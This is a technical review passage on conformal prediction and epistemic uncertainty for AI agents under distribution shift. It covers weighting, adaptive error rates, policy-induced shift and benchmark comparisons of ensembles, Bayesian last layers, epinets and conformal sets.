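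*What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh et al., 2026) finds a trace of epistemic uncertainty in full conformal prediction, an older version of the method that needs more computation. Full conformal prediction retrains the network on the calibration cases plus the new case, once for each possible label of the new case. A network with plenty of relevant data hardly changes when it trains on one wrong label, but a network with little relevant data changes a lot, so wrong labels get into its prediction set more easily.

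They call the resulting rise in a label's probability its formability, $\Phi$. For a Bayesian model, it gives the epistemic variance exactly:

$$\operatorname{Var}[p(c)] = \bar p(c)\,\Phi(c)$$

where $\bar p(c)$ is the average probability of label $c$ before the model sees the new case. Suppose half of a set of equally plausible models give a pedestrian a 10% chance of stepping out and half give 90%. After one observation of a pedestrian stepping out in that situation, Bayes' rule raises the average from 50% to 82%. Formability is 0.32, and the variance is 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16. If every model gives 50%, the observation changes nothing and both are zero.

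The difference in size between full and split sets is a poor measure of ignorance, because retraining also makes the network more accurate, which shrinks the sets, and because counting labels discards most of the information in the probabilities. Formability often did about as well as the best existing methods at identifying wrong predictions on images and graphs. A related measure was better at detecting off-distribution images. Formability requires retraining for every possible label, so the language model experiments replaced each retraining with a single small update and tested only multiple-choice questions. Split conformal prediction, which the robots above use, never retrains the network, so it doesn't provide this signal.

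## Conformal guarantees when the data change

Suppose split conformal prediction gives intervals of ±5 meters for braking distance, which cover 90% of outcomes on familiar roads. If the errors are Gaussian and twice as large on ice, the same intervals cover only 59% of outcomes there. If they are four times as large, coverage falls to 32%.

The intervals stay the same width, so an agent can't tell from them that coverage has fallen. A classifier's prediction sets can be just as misleading. If an overconfident network assigns a 97% probability to pneumonia for an unfamiliar X-ray, the set contains only pneumonia, whatever the patient has. An agent that asks for help only when its set has several labels would act without asking.

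Dividing each error by an ensemble's spread helps only if the spread grows as fast as the error. For example, if both double when an agent moves onto ice, a threshold set for 90% coverage still gives 90%. In Singh's test of a robot simulator, errors grew faster than the spread as runs got longer, so a single threshold on this ratio would not have maintained coverage.

A designer can add a separate alarm for changes in the data. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) suggests monitoring the conformal p-value of each new case, which is roughly the share of previously collected cases at least as unusual as the new one. If the data haven't changed, about 5% of new cases have a p-value below 0.05, so a long run of low values suggests a change. But an alarm that uses a network's features will miss an icy road if the network gives it the same features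 as a dry one.

### Coverage measured after a shift

Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, tested three models that classify photographs by matching them to written class names. They calibrated 90% sets on ordinary ImageNet photographs and measured coverage on other collections:

| Test images | CLIP | OpenCLIP | SigLIP |
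|---|---|---|---|
| New ordinary photographs | 88.8% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| Sketches | 86.1% | 86.0% | 86.4% |
| Artistic renditions | 90.1% | 87.5% | 90.5% |
| Photographs selected to be difficult | 81.7% | 64.9% | 73.9% |

The score for these sets is the total probability of all labels at least as likely as the true one. With the simpler score of 1 minus the true label's probability, coverage was 77% to 84% on sketches and 29% to 45% on the difficult photographs.

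Coverage was much lower than the averages for some groups of inputs. On sketches, 10% to 12% of the classes had coverage below 70%, and the worst had 0%. With 50 sketches per class, a method with true 90% coverage would leave almost no class below 70%. The set contained the true label 97% to 99% of the time when the model's top choice was right, but only 65% to 75% of the time when it was wrong.

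Sharma and Dutta found that a class's accuracy, confidence and coverage on the original photographs didn't predict whether it would fail on the sketches (correlations with sketch coverage were only 0.06 to 0.19). Separate thresholds for each class, the usual way to protect small groups, therefore didn't maintain coverage on the sketches. Even with the target raised from 90% to 99.9%, CLIP's worst class reached only 31% coverage, with sets that averaged 453 of the 1,000 labels.

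A shift doesn't always lower coverage. *The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (2025) took models that answer questions about images, calibrated them on one of six datasets and tested them on another. At a 90% target, average coverage was 92.8%, compared with 93.5% when the same dataset was used for both steps. Coverage fell below 90% for only six of the 30 pairs, though the method was already above the target without a shift. The lowest coverage was 83%, on two test datasets, one of them medical. When a different dataset was used for calibration, coverage of the same medical questions was 95%. Because results vary this much between pairs, the average is a poor guide for a designer who will use only one.

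The operator can also cause the shift by changing a model's settings after calibration, which changes the scores even if the questions come from the same source. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight language models with 12 combinations of settings, including quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, and temperature, which controls how spread out its probabilities are. They found that tests that keep the same settings after calibration can substantially overstate coverage in practice.

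A broken sensor has a similar effect. Moayedikia (2026), in *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities*, gives a network a separate threshold for each combination of working inputs, such as camera without lidar. This maintained the target coverage for every combination on one synthetic and three real problems. As with other group thresholds, each combination needs its own labeled calibration cases, and four inputs produce 15 combinations.

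### Weighting the calibration cases

If the new situations are more common versions of ones already in the calibration data, the designer can give those cases more weight. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each case by the density ratio

$$w(x) = \frac{\tilde p(x)}{p(x)}$$

where $p$ is the density of inputs during calibration and $\tilde p$ is their density in use. For a new input $x$, calibration case $i$ then counts for a share

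$$p_i = \frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^n w(X_j) + w(x)}$$

The new case's share is $w(x)$ divided by the same total. Its true score is unknown, so this share goes to an infinite score. The threshold is the smallest score for which the shares at or below it add up to at least $1-\alpha$.

Suppose the calibration data contain 89 dry roads and 10 icy ones, and every error on ice is larger than every error on a dry road. The ordinary 90% threshold is the 90th smallest error, which is the smallest error on ice. This threshold covers a new icy case about 9% of the time. If winter makes half of all roads icy, total coverage falls to about 55%.

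If icy roads were 10% of the calibration distribution and are now 50% of cases, each icy calibration case gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each dry one gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The weighted threshold becomes the second-largest error on ice. The resulting intervals cover a new icy case 82% of the time and a new dry case every time, for 91% coverage overall. The intervals become wider on dry roads as well as icy ones.

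The method makes two strong assumptions. The relation between inputs and outcomes, $P(Y \mid X)$, must stay the same, so weighting can't help a sepsis model when a hospital starts ordering lactate tests more routinely. The calibration data must also come from a distribution that includes every kind of input the agent will meet. If that distribution excludes icy roads, their density ratio is infinite, and no weights can show how large the errors on ice are.

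The designer rarely knows the density ratio but can estimate it from unlabeled inputs by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from deployment inputs. Each input $x$ then gets the weight $\hat p(x)/(1-\hat p(x))$, where $\hat p(x)$ is the classifier's estimated probability that $x$ came from deployment. This method requires many deployment inputs, so it can't protect an agent the first time it drives on an icy road. The ratio is also hard to estimate for inputs with many dimensions, such as images.

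Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighting on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, each described by five numbers. They created a shift by resampling the test data. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 82.2% of the shifted cases. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8% with the true ratio and 91.0% with an estimated ratio.

Weighting makes coverage less stable, because a few cases with large weights determine the threshold. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

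$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the example with icy roads, the 99 cases count as only about 36. If a new input's own share of the total weight exceeds $\alpha$, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every outcome. This is a useful warning for a cautious agent, but it depends on a good estimate of the ratio. In the wing experiment, one type of classifier sometimes gave a probability of 1 that an input came from the shifted data, which implied an infinite weight. To avoid this, the researchers limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

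### Weighted sets on unfamiliar problems

Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *In-Context Graphical Inference*, tested weighting after a larger shift. Their network predicts the probabilities of the states of many interacting variables. Some test problems were spin glasses, physics models in which tiny magnets, each pointing up or down, pull on one another in conflicting ways. The test problems were at lower temperatures than any in the training data, which makes the conflicts harder to resolve. The researchers estimated the weights with a classifier that distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar problems.

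| Unfamiliar problems | Target | Ordinary sets | Weighted sets | Average set size | Network's ECE | Ensemble's ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spin glass, all magnets linked | 90% | 81.2% | 89.8% | 1.82 → 2.15 | 0.052 | 0.245 |
| Spin glass, 3D lattice | 90% | 84.5% | 90.2% | 1.75 → 2.05 | 0.045 | 0.188 |
| Protein side chains | 80% | 78.5% | 81.5% | 3.45 → 3.85 | 0.058 | 0.215 |

Weighting restored most or all of the lost coverage, with sets 12% to 18% larger. The sizes for spin glasses are puzzling because a prediction set for a magnet with two states can't contain more than two values. The effective sample sizes were between 315 and 525. Weighting left the ECE unchanged because it adjusts the sets, not the network's probabilities.

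A deep ensemble was much worse calibrated on the unfamiliar problems than on familiar ones, where its ECE was 0.085. Ordinary conformal sets built on the ensemble covered 71.5% of outcomes on the first kind of spin glass. Cheng and colleagues report no weighted sets for the ensemble, so it's unclear whether weighting would have restored their coverage. The ensemble's sets covered only 88.5% of outcomes even on familiar problems, at a 95% target. That shouldn't happen with exchangeable data, so the shift may not explain all of the ensemble's low coverage. One possible cause is that the researchers reserved some of the largest familiar problems for testing.

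### Adjusting the error rate after each miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, need no density ratio and allow $P(Y \mid X)$ to change. Their method watches whether each set contained the true outcome and adjusts the error rate for the next one:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\alpha_t$ is the rate used for case $t$, $\gamma$ is a step size, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.1 and the paper's step size of 0.005, the first steps might be:

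| Case | Error rate used | Result | Next error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | Miss | 0.0955 |
| 2 | 0.0955 | Miss | 0.0910 |
| 3 | 0.0910 | Covered | 0.0915 |
| 4 | 0.0915 | Covered | 0.0920 |

A miss lowers the rate and makes the next prediction set larger. Nine covered cases cancel one miss, so the rate settles only when about one case in ten is a miss.

Because the rate can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1, the total of all adjustments is limited. This gives a bound that holds for any sequence of data, even one that an adversary chose:

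$$\Bigl|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \text{err}_t - \alpha\Bigr| \;\le\; \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

With the values above, the right-hand side is $181/T$. The share of misses is at most 11.8% after 10,000 cases, but it could be as high as 28.1% after 1,000. For the first 100 cases, the bound is above 100% and so doesn't limit the share of misses. Gibbs and Candès argue that mild assumptions about the shift would not improve the bound much without a good starting value for the error rate.

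A cautious agent may not survive the misses that occur before the method adapts. If every error on ice were larger than every calibration error, the agent's intervals would miss 23 times in a row on its first icy roads before the adjusted error rate fell below zero and the method returned an unlimited interval. A step size of 0.05 would reduce this to three misses, but would also make the intervals fluctuate more in ordinary conditions.

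Correct long-run coverage can also come from useless prediction sets. If the calibration scores stay the same and the agent remains on ice, the method eventually settles into a cycle of nine infinitely wide intervals followed by one finite interval that misses the true value. Coverage is then exactly 90%, although no interval is both informative and correct. Adding recent errors to the calibration data would prevent this.

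The method also needs the true outcome soon after each prediction. This is easy for stock prices, but a doctor may not learn for months whether a prediction was right, and an agent never observes the outcome of a treatment it didn't choose. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock prices. For Fannie Mae, a US mortgage company, the adaptive method kept coverage near 90% during the 2008 financial crisis, while a fixed error rate did not. They measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days, about two years, so a week of poor coverage could go unnoticed.

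The 2021 paper also has a result about coverage over shorter periods, but that result assumes that the size of the shift is known, the data follow a particular kind of random process and the prediction model stays fixed. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) drops all three assumptions, which it describes as unrealistic. Its method also adapts to changes in the speed of the shift, but it still learns from past outcomes.

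### Bounds without exchangeability

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, calculate how much coverage a shift can remove. The designer gives each calibration case a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, with higher weights for cases that probably resemble the new one. The new case has a weight of 1, and dividing each weight by the total gives the share $\tilde w_i$. Then

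$$P(Y \in C(X)) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^n \tilde w_i\, d_{\text{TV}}\bigl(R,\,R^{(i)}\bigr)$$

where $R$ is the list of all scores, including the new one, and $R^{(i)}$ is the same list after the new case and case $i$ trade places. The total variation distance $d_{\text{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It is zero if the cases are exchangeable, so the weights then do no harm to the guarantee. Only changes in the scores matter, so even a large change in the inputs is harmless if the errors keep the same distribution.

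One natural choice is to reduce the weight by 1% for every step into the past. If the data changed abruptly $k$ cases ago and have been stable since, coverage falls by at most $0.99^k$. With a 90% target, this guarantees nothing ten cases after the change, 53% coverage after 100 cases, and 85% after 300. As with online adjustment, the agent has the least protection just after the change.

The bound is more useful for gradual drift. If the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 in total variation per step, the error rate can exceed its target by at most 2 percentage points. An agent with a 10% target would then have an error rate of at most 12%, but one with a 0.1% target could have a rate as high as 2.1%, which is 21 times its target.

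Barber and colleagues tested the weights on 3,444 measurements of electricity transfers between two Australian states. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 85.2% of outcomes, and coverage was much lower for a long period in the middle of the data. Giving recent cases more weight raised coverage to 89.0% and widened the intervals by 7%. When the researchers also fitted the prediction model with more weight on recent data, coverage was 89.3% and the intervals were 7% narrower than the ordinary ones. When they shuffled the data to remove the drift, every version had about 90% coverage.

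The designer needs only a rough idea of which past cases resemble the present one, but can't check the bound without knowing the distances. Without further assumptions, the designer also can't tell in advance whether coverage will be too low or too high. For example, coverage falls if outcomes become noisier over time and rises if they become less noisy. Barber and colleagues point out that no method can guarantee coverage on an entirely new distribution without further assumptions.

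### When the agent causes the shift

An agent that acts on its prediction sets changes the data it later receives. Suppose a system designs proteins, measures some of them, and uses the results to choose which to make next. The new inputs then depend on the earlier measurements. Researchers call this feedback covariate shift. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends weighted conformal prediction to such data in principle. The agent's designer may know the probabilities this method needs, unlike with most shifts, because the agent's own policy determines them.

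That guarantee covers a policy chosen independently of the sets. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, explain that it no longer holds if the agent uses the sets to choose its policy, because the agent then tends to pick policies whose risk looks lower than it is. Suppose ten policies each cause harm in 15% of cases, and the agent tests each on 50 separate cases. Each policy has a 22% chance of causing harm in 10% or fewer of its test cases. There is a 92% chance that at least one of the ten does so, and an agent with a 10% limit would then use a policy whose true rate is 15%.

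Their method starts from a policy that the designer knows to be safe and limits how far a new policy can depart from it. The limit is a cap on the likelihood ratio, the new policy's probability of an action divided by the safe policy's. The same ratio converts records of the safe policy into an estimate of the new policy's risk:

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[\ell] = \mathbb E_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi(A\mid X)}{\pi_0(A\mid X)}\,\ell\right]$$

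where $\pi_0$ is the safe policy, $\pi$ is the new one and $\ell$ is the loss from an action. Suppose the safe policy took action B in 10 of 1,000 cases, B caused harm twice, and no other action caused any. A policy that takes B 20% of the time has a ratio of 20 for B, so its estimated risk is 20 × 2/1,000 = 4%. With a 5% limit, the agent could take B up to 25% of the time, before any correction for the small sample.

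To avoid the selection problem, the method raises the cap from safe to aggressive values and accepts a value only if it and every safer value tried meet the limit, with a conservative adjustment. The system can enforce the cap by drawing actions and rejecting some, without retraining either policy. An action the safe policy never takes has an infinite ratio, so the agent can't take it.

Prinster and colleagues applied their approach to medical question answering, where it limited the share of false claims, and to choosing which data to collect. In a protein-design task, moderate risk limits even improved the results, because the system wasted fewer tests on infeasible designs. The guarantee assumes that the environment responds to each action as before and that changing one calibration case has little effect on the result.

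Like the basic coverage guarantee, this one holds on average over possible calibration sets, so the risk can exceed the limit for the particular set an agent has. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) raises this objection and proposes a method that keeps the risk within its limit with high probability over the calibration data.

### Pedestrians who respond to the car

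A car can also change how other people behave. If it drives slowly because its prediction sets are large, pedestrians may cross in front of it more often, and the sets may no longer fit. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, address this by changing the car's policy in stages:

1. The car starts with a safety radius around each pedestrian's predicted path that is large enough to be safe, such as 2 meters.
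2. It drives repeatedly with a fixed policy and records how far pedestrians stray from their predicted paths.
3. Conformal calibration turns these distances into a radius for the current policy.
4. The system adds a bound on how much the next policy could change the pedestrians' paths, and plans with the larger radius.

If the recorded distances give a radius of 0.8 meters and the new policy could move pedestrians by at most 0.3 meters, the next radius is 1.1 meters. Adding this margin protects the car at every stage, whereas online adjustment relies on later successes to balance early failures.

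For a 10% error rate with 99% confidence in the calibration, the formula requires at least 231 calibration runs after each change of policy. With exactly 231 runs, the radius is the largest distance recorded. With 1,000 runs, it is the 948th smallest.

The added bound can also make the radius very large. It depends on constants that limit how strongly pedestrians respond to the car and how quickly small differences grow. If a difference can grow by 10% at each time step, it can become about 117 times as large after 50 steps. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a similar added margin for other controllers and also assumes a known limit on how much a change of policy can increase the scores.

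*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) presents a method that recalibrates repeatedly as the other agents respond, and gives conditions under which this process converges. In simulations with two or three agents, the method improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods without making the controlled agent overly cautious. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car and pedestrian and on a quadcopter. Researchers can calculate how strongly a simulated pedestrian responds to a car, but it's unclear how they would establish a reliable limit on that response for real pedestrians.

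## The methods compared off-distribution and at scale

Most of the results so far come from papers that each introduce one method and test it with their own networks, data and scores. Ranking the methods fairly requires tests that hold all three constant. Such tests exist for ensembles and Bayesian last layers, but they hardly cover epinets and don't cover gated linear networks.

### The 2019 benchmark

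Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large comparison under distribution shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained classifiers on images, text and online advertising data, then tested them on data increasingly different from the training data. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used 16 kinds of image distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths. They compared ordinary networks, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks, a Bayesian network with uncertain weights in every layer, and two methods that treated only the last layer as uncertain.

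Accuracy and calibration both got worse with every method as the distortions became stronger. All the methods had similarly low ECE under weak distortions, but ensembles had the lowest ECE and the highest accuracy under stronger ones. Five members provided most of the benefit, though adding more, up to 50, still helped. Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary images, but its ECE rose considerably as the distortions grew, so a designer who checked it only on ordinary test data would have trusted it too much.

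In tests on handwritten digits, the fully Bayesian network was the least accurate method on ordinary test images, but it had the best Brier score by a wide margin when the digits were rotated or moved far enough. Given images that were not digits, most methods still predicted a digit with high confidence.

Ovadia and colleagues also doubled the number of filters in single networks to check whether ensembles did better only because they were larger. The wider networks were no better under medium or strong distortions. Abe and colleagues later found that one wider network nearly matched an ensemble of four, so the answer may depend on the architecture and the strength of the shift.

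### The 2026 benchmark

Hofman and colleagues published a much broader comparison in November 2026. They applied 23 methods to the same ImageNet classifier, a ResNet50, and ran each with three random seeds. The table shows a selection:

| Method | Abstention score | AUROC, near shift | AUROC, far shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
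| Deep ensemble, ten members | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Same ten members, credal score | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| Ten output layers on one shared network | 0.902 | 0.681 | 0.733 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| Variational last layer | 0.917 | 0.683 | 0.708 |
| SNGP | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| Evidential network | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| Posterior network | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 |

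The abstention score is the classifier's accuracy on the images it still answers, averaged as the share it declines rises from none to nearly all, starting with the most uncertain images. The near-shift collections contain objects that resemble ImageNet classes but belong to none of them, and the far-shift collections contain images of textures, plants and animals.

On the abstention task, the ensemble reduced the average error on answered images only from 7.3% to 6.5%. On CIFAR-10 the relative reduction was larger, from about 0.7% to 0.3%.

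The ensemble clearly beat the single network on far shift, but by only 0.006 on near shift. Temperature scaling gave more than half of the ensemble's improvement on far shift and nearly twice the ensemble's improvement on near shift. But it lowered the abstention score, so it isn't a complete substitute for an ensemble.

The ImageNet ensemble was probably weaker than a true deep ensemble. All ten members started from the same pretrained weights and differed only through the randomness of further training, which probably reduced their disagreement. On CIFAR-10, where the members trained from scratch, the ensemble was also clearly better on near shift, with an AUROC of 0.901 against 0.872.

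Sharing nearly the whole network was much worse. When ten output layers shared one CIFAR-10 network, their disagreement detected unfamiliar images no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50 for both near and far shift. The same design scored well on abstention on CIFAR-10 (0.994), so a designer who tested only abstention would miss the problem.

The two evidential methods, which output a distribution over the class probabilities in a single pass, did worse than the single network on all three ImageNet tasks. The posterior network was barely better than chance at detecting unfamiliar images.

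### Last layers and the choice of score

The Laplace approximation used only one network and matched the ensemble at detecting unfamiliar ImageNet images. Hofman and colleagues say the method is usually applied to only part of the network, such as the last layer, but they don't give the settings they used. On CIFAR-10, the approximation was slightly worse than the single network on both kinds of shift.

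The variational last layer's results were much less favorable in the 2026 benchmark than in tests by its developers, who reported a higher AUROC than an ensemble for telling CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers. On far shift for CIFAR-10 in the benchmark, it scored 0.861, the ensemble 0.928 and the single network 0.912. One likely reason is that the developers used the probability of the most likely class as the detection score, while the benchmark used the disagreement between samples from the posterior. On ImageNet, the benchmark also used the diagonal approximation.

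The choice of score affects the results even when the trained networks stay the same. The credal score in the table uses the ensemble's ten members. For each class, it takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives. The score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy among all distributions within those limits. On CIFAR-10, using this score raised the AUROC for far shift from 0.928 to 0.952.

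Other scores can lower an ensemble's AUROC. Measuring disagreement as the average squared difference between the members' probabilities and their mean reduced the ImageNet ensemble's AUROC on far shift from 0.820 to 0.791, only slightly above the single network's 0.779. A third score depends only on the class that the averaged prediction ranks highest, and is zero whenever all members rank the same class first. With that score, SNGP's AUROC on photographs of plants and animals fell from 0.781 to 0.506.

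The division into near and far shift is also rough. The ensemble had an AUROC of 0.849 on one near collection, higher than on either far collection, and 0.717 on the other near collection. An agent that performed well on one collection could easily do much worse on another.

### Tests with known outcome distributions

An ordinary test image has one label, which can't show whether a prediction of 70% was right for that image, so Hofman and colleagues also used images that many people had labeled. If 7 of 10 annotators choose a class, the researchers can compare the ensemble's prediction directly with a target probability of about 70%.

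The target fell within the range of the ten ensemble members' predictions for every class at once on 3.6% of images of mouse bone, 26.7% of MRI scans and 30.5% of synthetic shapes. In most cases, the ensemble's spread was too narrow to include the target, even without distribution shift. However, the targets are noisy, so some would fall outside even a good range. The bone images had about 15 labels each, which gives the estimate of a true 50% share a standard error of 13 percentage points.

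The conformal results show the gap between average coverage and coverage for individual cases. On the bone images, prediction sets built from the simplest score with a 90% coverage target contained a randomly drawn annotator's label 90.0% of the time. But the labels in the set together had at least 90% of the annotators' votes for only 74% of the images. A score that adds up the probabilities of the most likely labels raised this share to 79%, but the average set grew from 1.46 to 1.82 labels, out of a possible three.

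On the MRI scans, the simplest score covered only 85.7% of labels on average. Each of the ten random splits of the 310 images left about 31 for calibration and 31 for testing, so the shortfall could easily be due to chance. None of these conformal tests involved a distribution shift.

### VOLTA and its limits

*VOLTA* (April 2026) is one of the few comparisons that include both an epistemic neural network and split conformal prediction. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, the epistemic network had an AUROC of 0.789 and an ECE of 0.028. Conformal set size, used as a detection score, had an AUROC of 0.780. Temperature scaling did about as well, with an AUROC of 0.777 and an ECE of 0.027.

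This is weak evidence about epinets. The tested version used eight index values and lacked the fixed random network of a full epinet. Its detection score was the entropy of the averaged prediction, which did not measure how much predictions varied with the index.

The comparison also favors the paper's own method, which used features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, while the competing methods trained a small network from scratch. It didn't include a plain deep ensemble. The paper's text puts the ECE of Monte Carlo dropout above 0.04, but its main table gives 0.0185. If the table is right, dropout had better detection than the new method and only moderately worse calibration (the new method's ECE was 0.010), so the supposed trade-off between detection and calibration is much weaker.

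### Language models

Direct comparisons on language models are narrower. Wilson and colleagues tested last-layer and all-layer posteriors on GPT-2, using familiar film reviews. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested much larger models, but compared ensemble disagreement only with a single model's entropy.

Hofman and colleagues also ran an experiment on a small Gemma 4 model. Their software has the model answer a question several times, groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy across the groups. Generating answers in batches reduced the time for 20 of them from about 66 seconds to 10. They measured only speed and didn't test whether high entropy went with wrong answers.

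None of the studies discussed here tests all five families on one large pretrained model. A designer choosing between an epinet and a Bayesian last layer for a large language model therefore has to rely on experiments that used different models, tasks and measures.

### From detection scores to decisions

The 2026 benchmark reports only AUROC for its shifted images, so it tests whether the uncertainty estimates rank the images correctly, but not whether the estimates are the right size. A controller that uses a lower confidence bound needs estimates that are right in both respects. The 2019 benchmark measured calibration under shift, but with older networks and fewer methods.

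These AUROC values are low even for an agent that only needs to rank inputs by uncertainty. Suppose uncertainty scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow Gaussians with equal spread, and the agent accepts false alarms on 5% of familiar inputs. It would then catch 29% of unfamiliar inputs at an AUROC of 0.779 and 36% at 0.820. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, an agent with the higher AUROC would stop for 36 of them and for 495 familiar inputs, and would act on the other 64 unfamiliar inputs without asking.

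Image distortions are also mild compared with the shift that a policy can cause. Blur doesn't depend on the network's errors, but a policy in training can move toward errors that all ensemble members share, as happened with reward models. A fixed set of unfamiliar photographs can't be used to measure how often a policy would find such errors.

Gradual change may be hard to detect as well. Hofman and colleagues ran a small demonstration with decision trees that kept learning from simulated loan applications. An abrupt change in the applicants briefly raised epistemic uncertainty, but a gradual one hardly affected it. The trees may have learned about the new applicants quickly enough that their uncertainty should not have risen. Decision trees are not neural networks, but the result suggests that designers should test gradual shifts separately from abrupt ones.

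Few comparisons measure the quality of the resulting decisions. The closest in the 2026 benchmark is active learning, in which a model chooses the examples that people should label next. This resembles an agent's choice of when to ask for help. Hofman and colleagues measured average accuracy as the number of labels grew:

| How the model chose examples | Handwritten letters | Synthetic table |
|---|---|---|
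| Single network, random choice | 93.4% | 87.5% |
| Single network, smallest gap between its top two classes | 95.9% | 89.0% |
| Deep ensemble, disagreement | 96.0% | 78.3% |
| Deep ensemble, total uncertainty | 95.9% | 85.7% |

On the synthetic table, asking where the ensemble disagreed most did much worse than asking at random with one network. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble did better than the single network, but mainly because it was a better classifier. Even with randomly chosen examples, it matched the single network's best result. These tests don't include harmful outcomes or any downside to asking, so they are only indirect evidence about caution.

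### Cost and evidence

Gillis and Trappenberg compare how much computation several methods need relative to training and running a single network. An ensemble of $M$ members needs $M$ times as much for both, a last-layer Laplace approximation needs one additional calculation after training, and a conformal wrapper needs calibration data but almost no computation. In the 2026 benchmark, a single ImageNet model took about 3 hours to train on one graphics processor, compared with about 25 hours for ensemble-based methods.

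Gillis and Trappenberg rate last-layer Laplace as close to or below an ordinary network at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and SNGP as much better, but this order was reversed on ImageNet in the 2026 benchmark. They base their ratings on studies with different networks and datasets, and warn that the ratings are only indicative. They also recommend comparing methods that use the same amount of computation, which the 2026 benchmark did not do.

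The table below combines these comparisons with evidence from earlier sections. "Scale" here means checking stated uncertainty against actual errors or frequencies after a shift.

| Method | What it computes | Extra training | Extra computation in use | Largest model tested | Shift tested | Scale checked after shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated linear network | Pseudocount | Only counting | Almost none | 111 neurons | Untested | Untested |
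| Deep ensemble | Disagreement | One full run per additional member | One full pass per additional member | 9.7 billion parameters per member; 671 billion for two related models | Distorted and unfamiliar images, specialized text, answers optimized against a reward model | Yes, on distorted images |
| Bayesian last layer | Posterior variance | One calculation after training, or joint training | Small if the layer is narrow | Features from a 175-billion-parameter language model | Distorted and unfamiliar images | Partly, on distorted images |
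| Epinet | Variation across index values | Small additional networks | Under half of the total with 1,000 index values on ImageNet | 9 billion parameters | Distorted, difficult and unfamiliar photographs | Calibration only; size of the variation untested |
| Split conformal prediction | Prediction set | None, but needs labeled calibration cases | Almost none | GPT-4 Turbo, size undisclosed | Sketches, difficult photographs, changes over time, new policies | Yes, as coverage |

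The largest models and the clearest distribution shifts mostly appear in different experiments. For example, the last-layer test on the 175-billion-parameter model used reviews from the same collection as its training data, and the largest epinet test measured exploration. Success in both columns therefore doesn't mean that a method has worked on a large model in unfamiliar situations.

### Missing comparisons

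The comparative evidence is thinnest for gated linear networks. Neither general benchmark includes them, and none of the studies discussed here compares their pseudocounts with the other four methods after a distribution shift. The bandit ranking included a set of networks trained on different subsets of the data, but it measured exploration on familiar distributions.

The posterior network in the 2026 benchmark also computes a pseudocount, by estimating how many training examples of each class had features like those of the new input. Its poor results on ImageNet show that a count can fail badly at detecting unfamiliar inputs. However, its count comes from learned features and a density model, so the results may not apply to counts based on fixed gates.

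Studies have compared epinets directly with ensembles, including in the ImageNet test of joint predictions, but none of those discussed here compares a full epinet with a Bayesian last layer on the same shifted data. Only *VOLTA* tests epinets alongside conformal prediction, and its test is simplified.

Conformal prediction can use any of the other methods as its score, so it needs a different kind of comparison. A useful experiment would build prediction sets from a pseudocount, an ensemble's spread, a last layer's variance and an epinet's variation, using the same base predictor and calibration cases for each. It would measure coverage, set size and the harm from the agent's decisions after the agent's own policy had shifted the data distribution.
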